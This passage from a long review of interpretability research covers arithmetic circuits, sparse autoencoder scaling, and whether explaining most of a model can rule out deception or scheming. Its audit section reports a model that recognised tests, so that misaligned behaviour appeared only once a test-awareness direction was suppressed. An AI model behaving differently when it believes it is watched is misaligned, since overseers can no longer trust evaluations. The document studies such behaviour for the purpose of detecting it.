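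In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, attention heads bring the two numbers together. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs convert it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark selected the most important 1 percent of neurons and replaced the input to each with a formula based on the helices. The formulas gave about 75 percent of the performance of the real inputs. But the researchers could not isolate the step that combines two helices into one, which is the core of the algorithm.

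The scores of 96 and 75 percent measure different things. Nikankin and colleagues got 96 percent by keeping the circuit's real activations and averaging out the rest of the model. This shows that they found the right components, but it doesn't test their descriptions of the neurons. Kantamneni and Tegmark got 75 percent on a harder test, in which they replaced real values with values from their formulas. That test covered only addition, and the helix did worse than a general-purpose summary of the activations on three of five other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5.

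The two descriptions may often apply to the same neuron. Suppose a neuron's input follows

*cos(2π(a + b − 2) / 10)*

The neuron's activation is highest when the sum ends in 2. Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe the neuron as reading the circle of 10, and Nikankin and colleagues could describe it as a heuristic for answers that end in 2. Similarly, a neuron that reads the circle of 100 can respond to a range of answers. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether to explain the neurons with a list of rules or a geometric account, not about what they do.

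The Clock account still differs from the heuristic one because it has the model build a single representation of the sum, which later neurons read. Many of the heuristics could instead respond directly to the two original numbers. To test this, an experimenter could give a model 27 + 36 and overwrite its representation of the sum with the one for 62. If the later neurons all switch to supporting 62, they depend on the shared representation, but if many still support 63, those neurons are using the original numbers by another route. Kantamneni and Tegmark's results favour a shared representation in GPT-J, but they found weaker evidence for it in Llama3.1-8B and allow that the Clock algorithm may be one method among several.

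*Convergent Evolution* (2026) gives a reason to expect different results for different models. In networks trained on addition from scratch, how a network splits numbers into tokens determined whether circular representations appeared. If an answer takes several tokens, the network has to calculate each one as a sum that wraps around at 1,000, which produces circles. If the answer is a single token, several strategies work, and the resulting representation varies randomly with the training method. Both of the earlier studies used numbers that the models treat as single tokens.

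*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) summarises another account, from Anthropic's work on larger models, in which coarse and fine-grained processing of numbers follow separate pathways. One could read this as a short list of heuristics or as a rough version of the helix, with the line giving the approximate size and the circle of 10 giving the last digit. Researchers can't say which of all these accounts would still hold as the explained share grows until they test them on one model with one measure.

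### Circuits made of smaller pieces

Anthropic reached its account by circuit tracing, a 2025 method that builds circuits out of learned features instead of whole attention heads. The features don't reproduce a model's activations exactly, so researchers add an error term to make up the difference. This term has no interpretation, so if an answer depends heavily on it, the circuit can reproduce the answer without explaining it. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao describes circuit tracing as giving up some rigour in order to work on the most advanced models.

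His own team at OpenAI made the opposite trade-off with its sparsely connected models, whose small circuits pass a somewhat stricter test than the one for indirect objects. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of each head outside their circuit with its average over sentences that followed the same template but had random names. That average still contains information the sentences share, such as the fact that a name comes next. Gao's team used averages over all of the model's training text, which removes this information, so the circuit itself must compute that the sentence calls for a name.

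Gao acknowledges that even this is weaker than full causal scrubbing. He suggests linking a sparse model's internal representations to those of an ordinary model on a narrow set of inputs. If that worked for the indirect-object task, researchers could check whether the 26 heads in GPT-2 Small's circuit reduce to a few simple parts, and whether the backup and opposing heads are still needed.

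## What finer decompositions of a model find

A circuit built from learned features can be no more complete than the dictionary that supplies them. Researchers can enlarge the dictionary while keeping the model and method fixed, which gradually increases the share of the model they can explain. Few other experiments isolate the effect of explaining more so well, provided researchers also check what the added entries represent.

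### What the added entries are

Many of the entries that larger dictionaries add stand for rarer things of a familiar sort. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic looked for entries for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods in the dictionaries they had trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. They found that whether a dictionary had an entry for one of these depended predictably on how often it came up in text, according to Engels, Smith and Tegmark's *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). A small dictionary might have an entry for gold but none for ytterbium, and a larger one would add ytterbium as another entry of much the same kind.

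Other additions rearrange what a smaller dictionary already had. One example is feature splitting, which Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2023. A larger dictionary might replace a single entry for legal language with separate entries for contracts, statutes and court rulings. In the dialogue with his colleagues, Greenblatt cited splitting to support his suspicion that a label like "French neuron" misses much of what makes the neuron useful.

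Absorption, which David Chanin and colleagues named in 2024, is harder to notice. Suppose a dictionary has an entry for animals, and a larger one adds an entry for giraffes. The giraffe entry's direction can include the animal direction, so the autoencoder can leave the animal entry off at the word "giraffe". Training rewards this because it uses fewer active entries. A researcher who labels the broad entry "animals" after reading a few hundred examples will be wrong about giraffes, and probably about other animals that have their own entries.

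Splitting and absorption change the labels but not the model, so they are not revisions, though they can look like them. The model may still use the general property of being an animal. The larger dictionary has only made it easier to write the activations as a short sum without that property.

In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask moved entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one to separate new information from rearranged information. Some entries improved the smaller dictionary when added, so they must have carried information it lacked. Others could replace entries that already behaved similarly, so they mostly expressed information it already had more sparsely.

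In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) tested whether the entries of a large dictionary are basic units by training a second autoencoder on the dictionary's own directions. Entries often turned out to be combinations of entries from a smaller dictionary, as if "giraffe" were a sum of "animal", "African" and "tall". They concluded that small dictionaries are incomplete and that large ones are not made of basic units. They suggested that researchers either look for another method or choose a dictionary size that suits the task.

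These results mostly favour the view that explaining more of a model gives more of the same kind of explanation, because rarer concepts and recombined concepts are not new kinds of mechanism. But they undermine the hope that a large enough dictionary would converge on a final list of the model's features.

Some entries may not reflect anything the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models of many sizes and on versions of them with random weights. In many settings, common quality scores and automatic explanations did not distinguish the two. Sam Marks found patternless features in a randomised Pythia-70M, which suggests that the scores may miss a difference people can see. But a random network has learned nothing, so when its entries score well, the regularities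 must come from the text or the network's design. The number of well-scored entries is therefore not evidence that a model has learned that many mechanisms.

What an autoencoder finds depends on its design as well as its size. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) argues that each design builds in assumptions about how a model encodes concepts, and that changing the design can expose new concepts or hide ones that another design found. An effect of design can therefore be mistaken for an effect of size.

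### Features too rare to find

In July 2024 Chris Olah of Anthropic suggested in the company's *Circuits Updates* that most of a model's features might never appear in any dictionary. One dictionary of 13 million features had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah reckoned that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, which suggests that the model has at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary, or over a billion.

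Olah called these missing features dark matter, after the matter in astronomy that nobody can observe directly but that has observable effects. He compared dictionary learning to a telescope. Early telescopes showed only the brightest stars, which correspond to the most common features, and better ones show fainter stars, but a large part of the sky may stay dark. If a feature occurs once in a billion tokens, a training set of 100 billion tokens contains it only about a hundred times, and the autoencoder can reduce its error far more by using a dictionary entry for something common. Olah thought that features rarer than some level might be impossible to find unless dictionary learning becomes orders of magnitude more efficient.

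This is mostly a claim about quantity. A feature for a coffee shop would be much like one for a neighbourhood, and Olah expected each rare feature to matter less because it is seldom active. He also raised the possibility of what he called memorisation features, each of which would help to recite one particular text. These could be an exception, since they might work differently from features for places and people.

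The estimate also assumes that a model has a separate feature for each thing it can answer questions about. The model might instead represent a coffee shop by combining features for its neighbourhood, its trade and a few syllables of its name, and retrieve the street only when asked. Then there would be no feature for that particular shop, and a complete dictionary could have far fewer than a billion entries. But the dictionary would not contain the shop's address, which would be stored in the weights that retrieve it.

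### Error that stays as the dictionary grows

Engels and colleagues use "dark matter" differently, for the part of the activations that a dictionary fails to reconstruct. Gao and colleagues had already found that this error does not seem to shrink towards zero as the dictionary grows. Their best-fitting curve levels off at a constant, which they thought might come from denser structure in the activations, such as random noise.

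If the error came only from missing features, it should be easy to predict from the activations. If a dictionary has no entry for giraffes, for example, its error on text about giraffes points along the giraffe direction and is as large as the giraffe feature is strong. A linear formula can approximately estimate that strength from the activations. Linear formulas fit other kinds of error poorly. If an entry wrongly stays off whenever its feature is weaker than 2, the error equals the feature's strength up to 2 and then drops to zero.

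Engels and colleagues fitted linear formulas to predict the errors of several hundred existing autoencoders from the model's activations, using autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They took about 247,000 activations from 300 passages, fitted the formulas on 150,000 of them and tested on the rest. The formulas predicted between 15 and 72 percent of the variance in the error, depending on the autoencoder. Formulas for the size of the error alone predicted 70 to 95 percent of its variance.

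The main finding is that in the middle layers, with the number of active entries held at about 60, the linearly predictable part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew, while the rest stayed about the same size. With invented numbers, the unexplained variance might fall from 30 to 22 percent while the nonlinear error stays at 12 percentage points. In this pattern, a larger dictionary reduces only the linear part of the error, which presumably includes Olah's rare features. In the other layers they checked, the nonlinear part seemed to shrink somewhat, but few dictionaries were available to test.

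They then looked for differences between the two parts. For one dictionary with about 16,000 entries, they trained a new autoencoder on each part of its error. The autoencoder for the nonlinear part left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, against 54 percent for the linear part, and its entries scored about 5 percentage points lower for interpretability. Both differences are modest. Leaving out either part raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to the part's size, so the nonlinear error contains something the model uses, or at least something whose removal makes its predictions worse.

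Larger dictionaries also tended to do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones. If each new entry reduced the error on the few tokens that needed one rare concept, we might expect the errors to shrink more unevenly. This is only weak evidence against that idea, since most tokens could still be missing other rare features.

Together, the measurements are better evidence for a change in kind than Olah's argument is, because they point to error that a larger dictionary of the same sort may never remove. It is less clear whether this error comes from the model or the autoencoder. Engels and colleagues tried a more powerful way of choosing which entries to activate. It reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 percent but barely reduced the nonlinear part, so a poor choice of entries is probably not the main cause. The nonlinear part did shrink in dictionaries with more active entries per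 token, which suggests that the limit on active entries causes some of it. Dictionaries for earlier components could predict a further 4 to 14 percent of the nonlinear part.

Curvature in the activations may also explain some of the remaining error. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) fitted error curves to 844 autoencoders covering all 68 layers of the same two Gemma models, and related them to the dimension and curvature of the activations at each layer. Only six layers had enough dictionary sizes to estimate where the error would level off. At those six, the level varied with the geometry, as one would expect if short sums of straight directions leave a small error wherever the activations curve.

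### Covering a curve with straight pieces

A feature can be a curve or surface in the activations, such as the circle of compass directions imagined earlier, instead of a single direction. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small autoencoders on points from a plain circle. Autoencoders with more dictionary entries divided the circle into shorter arcs, each with its own entry, and the error kept falling slowly until there were dozens of entries. To someone reading the dictionary, the single circle would look like dozens of features.

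This could also stop a dictionary from finding other things. Michaud and colleagues treat training as a budget problem, in which the autoencoder divides its entries among features to make the following sum as small as possible:

*total error = sum over features of (how often the feature occurs × its error with the entries it gets)*

If every feature is a single direction, each needs only one entry, and a dictionary with *N* entries finds the *N* most common features. If a feature is a curve, another entry for it always helps a little. In one simulation, the most common feature was curved and all others were single directions, and a dictionary with 100 million entries found only 3 million features.

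A rough calculation shows how an autoencoder can keep dividing a curve instead of learning rare features. Suppose the *i*-th most common feature occurs in proportion to *i*^(−1.5), and the error on the curve falls as *n*^(−0.1) when *n* entries cover it. One more entry then reduces that error by about 0.1 × *n*^(−1.1), which is 1.6 × 10^(−10) when *n* is 100 million. Learning a single-direction feature reduces the error by the same amount if the feature ranks about 3.4 millionth. For any rarer feature, the autoencoder reduces the error more by using the entry to divide the curve again.

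If all the features are curved, the outcome depends on two exponents. Let feature frequencies fall as *i*^(−(1+α)) and the error on each feature as *n*^(−β). When β is smaller than α,

*features found ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α))*

The best available numbers don't settle how large the problem is. Michaud and colleagues measured β at about 0.05 for hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions. For α they suggest, very speculatively, the exponents of published scaling laws for language models, which range from 0.07 to 0.34. If α is 0.34, a dictionary ten times as large would find about six times as many features. If α is 0.07, it would find 9.6 times as many, and the curves would hardly matter.

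The problem may also not arise for real features. Features usually vary in strength, which turns a circle into a ring with some width. When Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders on shapes like this, the autoencoders stopped using extra entries after about two per dimension. The researchers consider this the strongest argument that real dictionaries avoid the problem. They also searched Gemma dictionaries for entries with almost the same direction, as neighbouring pieces of a curve would have. Some dictionaries had 10 to 100 of these, and in the one dictionary they examined closely, the nearest neighbour of each had never been active in 250 million tokens. They leave the question unresolved.

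In at least one case, researchers have replaced a set of dictionary entries with a curve, which changes the form of the explanation. To write text with a fixed line width, a model has to track how many characters the current line contains. In 2025, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described this count as a position on a curve, with each dictionary entry covering a range of counts. The entries were correct but incomplete, because a list of ranges doesn't show that they lie in order along one curve or that the model can compare positions on it.

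### Fifty variables and a thousand animals

In Bushnaq's imagined drawing network, enlarging the dictionary never changes the kind of explanation it gives. The network uses nearly all of its fifty variables for every animal, so a dictionary that listed them would need up to fifty active entries at a time. A dictionary with an entry for "giraffe", or the more exact "fat giraffe", needs only one. Each enlargement improves the score but takes the dictionary further from the variables that the network uses.

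Bushnaq expected this to be common. Variables that summarise a complicated world well can usually take any combination of values, as the temperature and volume of a gas can. They are therefore rarely zero, whereas sparse autoencoders are trained to find variables that are nearly always zero.

If language models do roughly one task at a time, as nostalgebraist replied, even variables that are always in use within a task are rarely in use overall. A model would waste space by reserving separate numbers for every task's variables, since it never has to represent the height of an animal in a drawing and the mood of a Latin verb at once. A dictionary also has limited space. Suppose there are 200 tasks, each with 50 variables and 1,000 common combinations of their values. Listing the variables takes 10,000 entries and listing the combinations takes 200,000, so only the variables would fit in a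 dictionary with 16,000 entries.

The reply is persuasive for small dictionaries, but it depends on their lack of space. A dictionary with 16 million entries could hold all 200,000 combinations many times over. If nostalgebraist is right that limited space keeps dictionaries from storing combinations, then enlarging them eventually removes that limit, and a higher explained share could come with a worse account of the computation.

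Bushnaq later described a version that allows for many tasks. In this example, a language model represents a thousand animals as directions in a fifty-dimensional space, with one dimension for each attribute. Some circuits read the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants. Others read the furriness direction to work out whether an animal may bother people with allergies. The model uses both kinds of direction as features. But the animal directions alone add up to the full activations, and so do the attribute directions, so a dictionary that included both at full strength would count everything twice. Halving all the strengths fixes the sum, but then no entry's strength matches the quantity that a circuit reads. Bushnaq concluded that researchers should work out the circuits first and infer the features from what those circuits read and write.

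### Taking apart the weights

Bushnaq and colleagues took this approach in 2026 when they decomposed a small language model's parameters. Each piece of a weight matrix reads one direction and writes another, and the pieces must add up to the original weights, apart from a small leftover. The pieces not marked as needed at a token must be removable, wholly or partly and in any combination, without changing the output. To enforce this, training searches for the combinations of removals that change the output most.

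The requirement about combinations should prevent splitting. Suppose some weights *W* handle all French text, and we try to split them into one piece for French news and one for French poetry. If each piece is half of *W*, removing the poetry piece damages the model on news. If each piece is a full copy of *W*, we need a third piece, −*W*, to keep the total at *W*. The news piece alone then works perfectly on news, but removing only the third piece leaves two copies of *W* and doubles the effect. Only a single piece for French works under every combination.

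Bushnaq and colleagues report that their pieces split less than those of transcoders and are about as easy to interpret. In the attention layers, they found pieces whose computation is spread over several heads, which studying one head at a time would miss. To test their understanding, they edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emoticons, and the edit worked as expected.

The explanation consists of parts of the weights rather than entries in a dictionary of activations. This difference came from a new method, not from an increase in the share of the model explained. The explanation's compute equivalent was close to that of the GPT-4 autoencoder, as far as two such different models can be compared.

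### The part a model can put into words

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, divides activations in yet another way. For each token in the vocabulary, its researchers look for the direction at a given layer that makes the model more likely to output that token, either next or later on. They make a small change to the residual stream, calculate how the final stream responds, and average over a thousand prompts:

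*J = average of (change in the final stream, now or later) / (small change in the stream at this layer)*

Multiplying by the matrix that turns the final stream into token scores gives one direction per token. Averaging picks out what the model could put into words in many contexts, rather than what it is about to output in one. The J-space consists of everything that can be written as a sum of a few of these directions, typically 25 or fewer.

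The J-space part of the activations varies by layer but never accounts for more than 10 percent of their variance. To see whether the rest behaves differently, the researchers recorded how Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents various concepts and split each representation into a J-space part, which held about 6 to 7 percent of the variance, and the remainder. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it, while they swapped the representation of its choice for that of another. The replacement appeared among the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials when they swapped only the J-space part, and in 5 percent when they swapped only the remainder, scaled to the same size.

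This result might be expected, because the researchers chose the directions for their effect on output words. A test with an unspoken intermediate step is more informative. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the spider without naming it. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the J-space changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 90 such prompts, swapping the J-space part of the intermediate concept changed the answer accordingly 61 percent of the time, and swapping the rest of the concept changed it 28 percent of the time. When the researchers held the J-space part at its original value while swapping the rest, the 28 percent fell to 6, so most of the rest's effect had gone through the J-space.

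Other tasks hardly depend on the J-space. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in this part of the activations. When asked to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

The line-width task that Gurnee's team studied gave a similar result. While the model was only wrapping lines, number words were absent from the J-space, and a swap meant to turn counts in the forties into counts in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the model was asked how many characters the line had, numbers appeared in the J-space, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. Explaining how the model reports the count would therefore reveal little about how it breaks the line.

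Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the two parts to a person's deliberate plans and the unnoticed processing that adjusts her posture. The paper provides stronger evidence of a change in content than any from larger dictionaries, because the two parts have different effects in the same experiment. This evidence applies most directly to researchers who explain whatever they can name and assume the rest is similar.

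Sparse autoencoders also find features in the 90 percent of the model outside the J-space, so the J-space is not the only part that researchers have begun to explain. The J-space method covers only concepts that fit in a single token, so a concept that takes two words to name may be left out for that reason alone. Part of the remainder could therefore be concepts of the same kind that lack a short name.

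## Whether near-complete explanation permits new conclusions

If a nearly complete explanation supports conclusions that a partial one can't, they are most likely to be claims that something is absent. Anthropic's researchers had to explain only a small part of a Claude model's activations to show that it uses the concept of a spider without mentioning it. Showing that the same model never considers deceiving its users would also require knowing what the rest of its activations do.

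### Finding a mechanism and ruling one out

A single finding can show that a mechanism is present. In the dialogue with his colleagues, Greenblatt thought interpretability might provide strong evidence of deception by leading researchers to inputs on which a model would try to take over. Anyone could then run the model on such an input and watch what it did, even if nobody had explained the other 99 percent of the network.

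How much a finding proves depends on how often researchers raise false alarms. Suppose researchers who explained every component of a harmless model would mistakenly report a harmful mechanism 1 percent of the time. If they explain a tenth of the components, they have about a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm. If the model does have a harmful mechanism in a random component, they have a 10 percent chance of finding it. A report is therefore about a hundred times as likely for a harmful model as for a harmless one. If they explain nine tenths of the components, both chances are nine times as high and the ratio is still about a hundred, so they are more likely to find a harmful mechanism, but the finding is no stronger as evidence.

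A search that finds nothing, however, can mislead if it covers only part of the model. Barez and colleagues describe a safety team that examines the 1,000 features most relevant to malicious behaviour after safety training. The team finds none that contributes to deception and concludes that the model has become safer. But it has missed features that can contribute to deception even though their descriptions look harmless. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers always report how much of the model their results cover.

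Better evidence about the explained part doesn't solve this problem. *Certified Circuits* (2026) presents a way to prove that a circuit stays stable when the data used to find it vary, but warns that people could mistake a certified circuit for a complete account of the model's behaviour.

### How much a clean search is worth

A simplified model shows how the evidence for absence grows. Suppose that a harmful mechanism, if there is one, sits in a single component at random, and that researchers always recognise it once they have explained that component. They have explained a share *f* of the components and found nothing. This outcome was certain if the model is harmless, and had a probability of 1 − *f* if it is harmful. The likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the result favours "harmless" over "harmful", is

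*likelihood ratio = 1 / (1 − f)*

The new odds that the model is harmless are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. The last column of the table is for researchers who initially thought there was a 20 percent chance that the model was harmful.

| Share of components explained | Likelihood ratio | Remaining chance that the model is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 20% |
| 50% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 10 | 2.4% |
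| 99% | 100 | 0.25% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 0.025% |

The curve has no threshold, but going from 90 to 99 percent explained multiplies the evidence by ten, as much as the first 90 percent did. In percentage points, though, the first 90 percent removes most of the risk. A company that would accept a 5 percent risk could stop at 79 percent, while one that would accept only a 1 in 1,000 risk would have to explain 99.6 percent.

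In 2023, Nanda was pessimistic about "enumerative safety", the plan of listing all of a model's features to rule out a deceptive one. He thought it would require explaining about 99.9 percent of them. Another participant in the dialogue replied that the interesting quantity is the likelihood ratio as a function of the proportion of features explained, and that there probably isn't a single threshold. These views are compatible in the simplified model, where the ratio changes smoothly with the proportion explained, but someone who needs a ratio of 1,000 has to reach 99.9 percent.

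The formula requires the share of components explained, and the share of the loss recovered can't be substituted for it. In the earlier calculation with a million skills, an explanation that recovered 99 percent of the loss covered only 76 percent of the skills. If the harmful mechanism is equally likely to be any of those million skills, the likelihood ratio is about 4, not the 100 that results from using 99 percent in the formula. An explanation that recovered 91 percent of the loss covered a tenth of the skills, which gives a ratio of 1.1. On these assumptions, even recovering the 98 or 99 percent of the loss that Greenblatt wanted for large models would provide only weak evidence that a rare mechanism is absent.

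### Where the mechanism might be

Researchers tend to explain the easy parts first, so the assumption of random placement may be badly wrong. Suppose the harmful mechanism, if present, lies in the hardest tenth of the components, which researchers leave until last. The likelihood ratio then stays at 1 until they have explained 90 percent of the network. It reaches 2 at 95 percent and 10 at 99 percent.

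A change of use is clearest in this version of the model. Until 90 percent of the network is explained, a clean search is no evidence that the mechanism is absent. But researchers would seldom know that the mechanism, if present, was in the hardest tenth. If they thought this and random placement equally likely, the ratio would be 1.8 at 90 percent and 18 at 99 percent.

A commenter on the dialogue assumed, more hopefully, that a scheming model would differ from a similar harmless one in at least 1 percent of its circuits, so examining several hundred at random should normally reveal it. In a model with a million circuits, a random sample of 500 is only 0.05 percent of the total, but it would miss every scheming circuit just 0.7 percent of the time. Finding none would therefore favor the harmless model by a likelihood ratio of about 150. If only one circuit differed, the ratio would be 1.0005.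 The argument also requires that researchers can tell a scheming circuit from an ordinary one, perhaps by its dependence on something that switches it between a deceitful mode and a power-seeking one.

Choosing the right measurement can matter more than explaining a larger share of a network. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) considers the distance between a network's actual mechanism and the nearest one that would make a claim about the network false. It measures this distance by how much information an experiment can provide to tell the two apart. If the available measurements look the same for both mechanisms, more data will not help. In one example, two systems can't be told apart by how they respond, but a single internal recording can distinguish them. The paper recommends estimating the distance in a pilot experiment, so that researchers can state in advance how much data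 they need, as in clinical trials.

### Parts that look harmless

Even an explanation of every component might miss a harmful mechanism. Greenblatt warned that researchers could turn a whole model into a program, understand each part, and still not foresee interactions between the parts that amount to scheming.

This puts a ceiling on the likelihood ratio. Let *q* be the probability that a harmful mechanism, if present, consists of an interaction that nobody would recognise from the explanations of its parts. Otherwise it sits in a random component, as before. Then

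*likelihood ratio = 1 / (q + (1 − q) × (1 − f))*

If *q* is 10 percent, the ratio is 5.3 when researchers have explained 90 percent of the components, 9.2 at 99 percent and 10 at 100 percent. The ratio no longer grows without limit as researchers explain the last 10 percent. Greenblatt doubted that interpretability would ever shift his odds against deceptive alignment (a model only pretending to share its developers' aims) by more than a factor of 10. He didn't derive this figure from a formula, but it equals the maximum ratio when *q* is 10 percent.

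The same ceiling applies if researchers sometimes explain the harmful component without recognising it. If they would overlook it one time in five, a clean search can't give a ratio above 5, however much of the network they explain.

To draw stronger conclusions, researchers have to understand how the parts combine. Greenblatt made an exception for a program with a very clean internal organisation, though he thought researchers were very unlikely to get one from a real model. Two complete explanations of the same network could therefore support different conclusions if one has a structure that limits which parts can interact and the other is a long list.

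### Useful conclusions without full coverage

Greenblatt listed several ways in which interpretability might be useful without explaining 99 percent of a model, and gave an objection to each. One was to explain only the components relevant to safety. Greenblatt doubted that anyone could do this without understanding the rest of the model. Researchers would also have to know which components are relevant. If there is a one in five chance that the mechanism lies outside the components they explain, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 5.

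Researchers could instead focus on tasks that strong models do especially well. In Greenblatt's example, GPT-4 solves 50 percent of a set of interview-level programming problems and GPT-3.5 solves 20 percent. An explanation of GPT-4 good enough to solve 40 percent would have to include something GPT-3.5 lacks. But he expected finding such an explanation to be about as hard as explaining 98 percent of performance on web text, because solving these problems involves so much of the model. Success would also be evidence about what the model can do, and would not rule anything out.

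Another hope was to rule out bad behaviour with only a coarse understanding of the model. People can already do this to some extent by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and perhaps they could also do it with the features in a dictionary. Greenblatt saw no particular reason to expect the important computation to be in the features rather than in what the dictionary leaves out. Engels and colleagues later gave this objection some support when they found that the error that larger dictionaries failed to remove still affected the model's predictions. Greenblatt wanted researchers to test directly whether they could rule out bad behaviour with existing methods.

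### Sam Marks's proposal

In a comment, Sam Marks added a proposal that needs even less coverage. Suppose a model has one feature for "this statement is true" and another for "humans believe this statement", and the two agree on every statement that people can label. Researchers who train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, on those statements can't tell which feature it has learned. Marks suggested collecting all the features that classify the labelled statements accurately, and accepting a new statement as true only if all of them classify it as true.

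If the real truth feature is in the collection and works well, the rule will reject falsehoods that merely convince people. Researchers don't need to explain the other features or the rest of the network. But the rule also rejects some true statements. If there are 20 features and each independently rejects 1 percent of true statements, 82 percent pass. Greenblatt worried that researchers might find 30,000 features that all look somewhat like truth, with no obvious place to draw the line. With that many, practically nothing would pass. The model might also have no feature for truth in the cases that matter, if representing truth there isn't very useful to it.

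Marks thought the connections between features could be used to narrow the collection. For example, a feature that depends on social-reasoning features is more likely to represent what humans believe. He cited a study of an image classifier in which researchers had only a rough idea of which attention heads dealt with texture, colour or location. They ablated the heads most likely to respond to misleading cues, and the classifier then generalised better without any new labels. Greenblatt guessed that this worked because the task was easy enough for the classifier to do even without a substantial part of the model.

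He also asked why choosing a feature should work better than training a probe. Their exchange led to a proposal to combine the two. Researchers would train several different probes for truth, then choose among them by examining the features each depends on. Greenblatt found this reasonable but doubted it would lead to very ambitious applications.

### Nanda's case for medium reliability

By 2025, Nanda was arguing that people should not expect interpretability to detect deception reliably. Wiblin asked him whether this was because deception could be in the 10 percent, or the 1 percent, that nobody understands. Nanda thought people should not expect such confidence from any area of safety research, but that "mediumly reliably" finding deceptive AI would still be very helpful.

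He also described how a successful experiment can mislead people about what a model lacks. In a well-known study, researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get there, it gave train directions to Rome. This didn't show that the old fact was gone, because the edit could have added a very strong new one that drowned it out. Later work found signs of this. If a user mentioned the tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model might answer Rome. Nanda thinks that attempts to make models forget dangerous knowledge often suppress it in the same way, and that someone with full control of the model can quite easily undo this.

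He therefore recommends combining several imperfect safeguards. In the simplified model, a search with a likelihood ratio of 2 and an independent test with a ratio of 5 give a combined ratio of 10, which is as much evidence as researchers would get from explaining 90 percent of the components. But if both checks miss the same harmful models, the second adds no evidence.

His team at Google DeepMind now chooses projects on this basis. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress by how well they reconstructed activations with few active entries. The team could lower the reconstruction error, but it didn't know how low the error had to be, or what a reduction short of zero meant. It now prefers proxy tasks, where success would be evidence of progress towards a safety goal. One such task was to build classifiers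 from a few autoencoder features. The team had predicted that these would generalize better to unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't.

A commenter on the announcement objected that demanding a clear route to impact steers researchers away from important scientific discoveries, since neither Newton nor Darwin could have predicted the uses of their theories. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. If this demand leaves few researchers pursuing nearly complete explanations, it will take longer to learn what such explanations would make possible.

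### Partial explanations in audits

The DeepMind team's main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0 percent, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its activations associated with this recognition and subtracted it, the measured rate rose to about 8 percent. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) emphasises how well this simple method worked compared with more complex ones.

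This partial account revealed misbehaviour, which overturned the conclusion that the model never misbehaved. Revealing misbehaviour takes much less coverage than ruling it out. The 8 percent may also be too low, because the subtraction only partly solved the problem. Anthropic ran tests of this type again in its 2026 audit of Claude Opus 4.6.

The same audit used natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One language model describes an activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct it from the description. The method covers one layer at a time, and the trained versions explained 60 to 80 percent of the variance. The descriptions contain many false details, so the researchers look for themes that recur over several tokens.

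Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case, the descriptions kept mentioning Russian long before the model wrote any. The question's reference to vodka does not seem to explain this, because the mentions began before the word appeared and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers found the same pattern for four other languages. They came to suspect that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they found such examples in the training data. The descriptions were partial and sometimes false, but they were enough to find the fault because the researchers could check their suspicion against the training data.

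In another case from the audit, the researchers came closer to claiming that something was absent. They rigged a code execution tool to return 492 for an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model was noticing the discrepancy, not planning to deceive. A separate method confirmed that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool. That supports their account of where the answer came from, but a plan to deceive could still have been in another layer or in the unexplained variance.

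Finding the faulty training data helped diagnose the model's behaviour, but it isn't an example of a partial explanation changing a release decision. Anthropic gave increased capabilities as its reason for keeping Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026. Its risk report for Opus 4.6 lists interpretability work as "exploratory", alongside several other kinds of evidence that the model couldn't undermine its alignment assessment.

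*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* sums up part of Anthropic's reasoning about risk as "absence of evidence is evidence of absence". In the simplified model, this inference is sound only if the search had a good chance of finding the mechanism if it was there. That condition is hard to meet under the definition of misalignment that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The definition counts a computation as misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person with full understanding would object to it, even if nobody can observe it. Under this definition, such understanding may require interpretability tools that don't exist yet.

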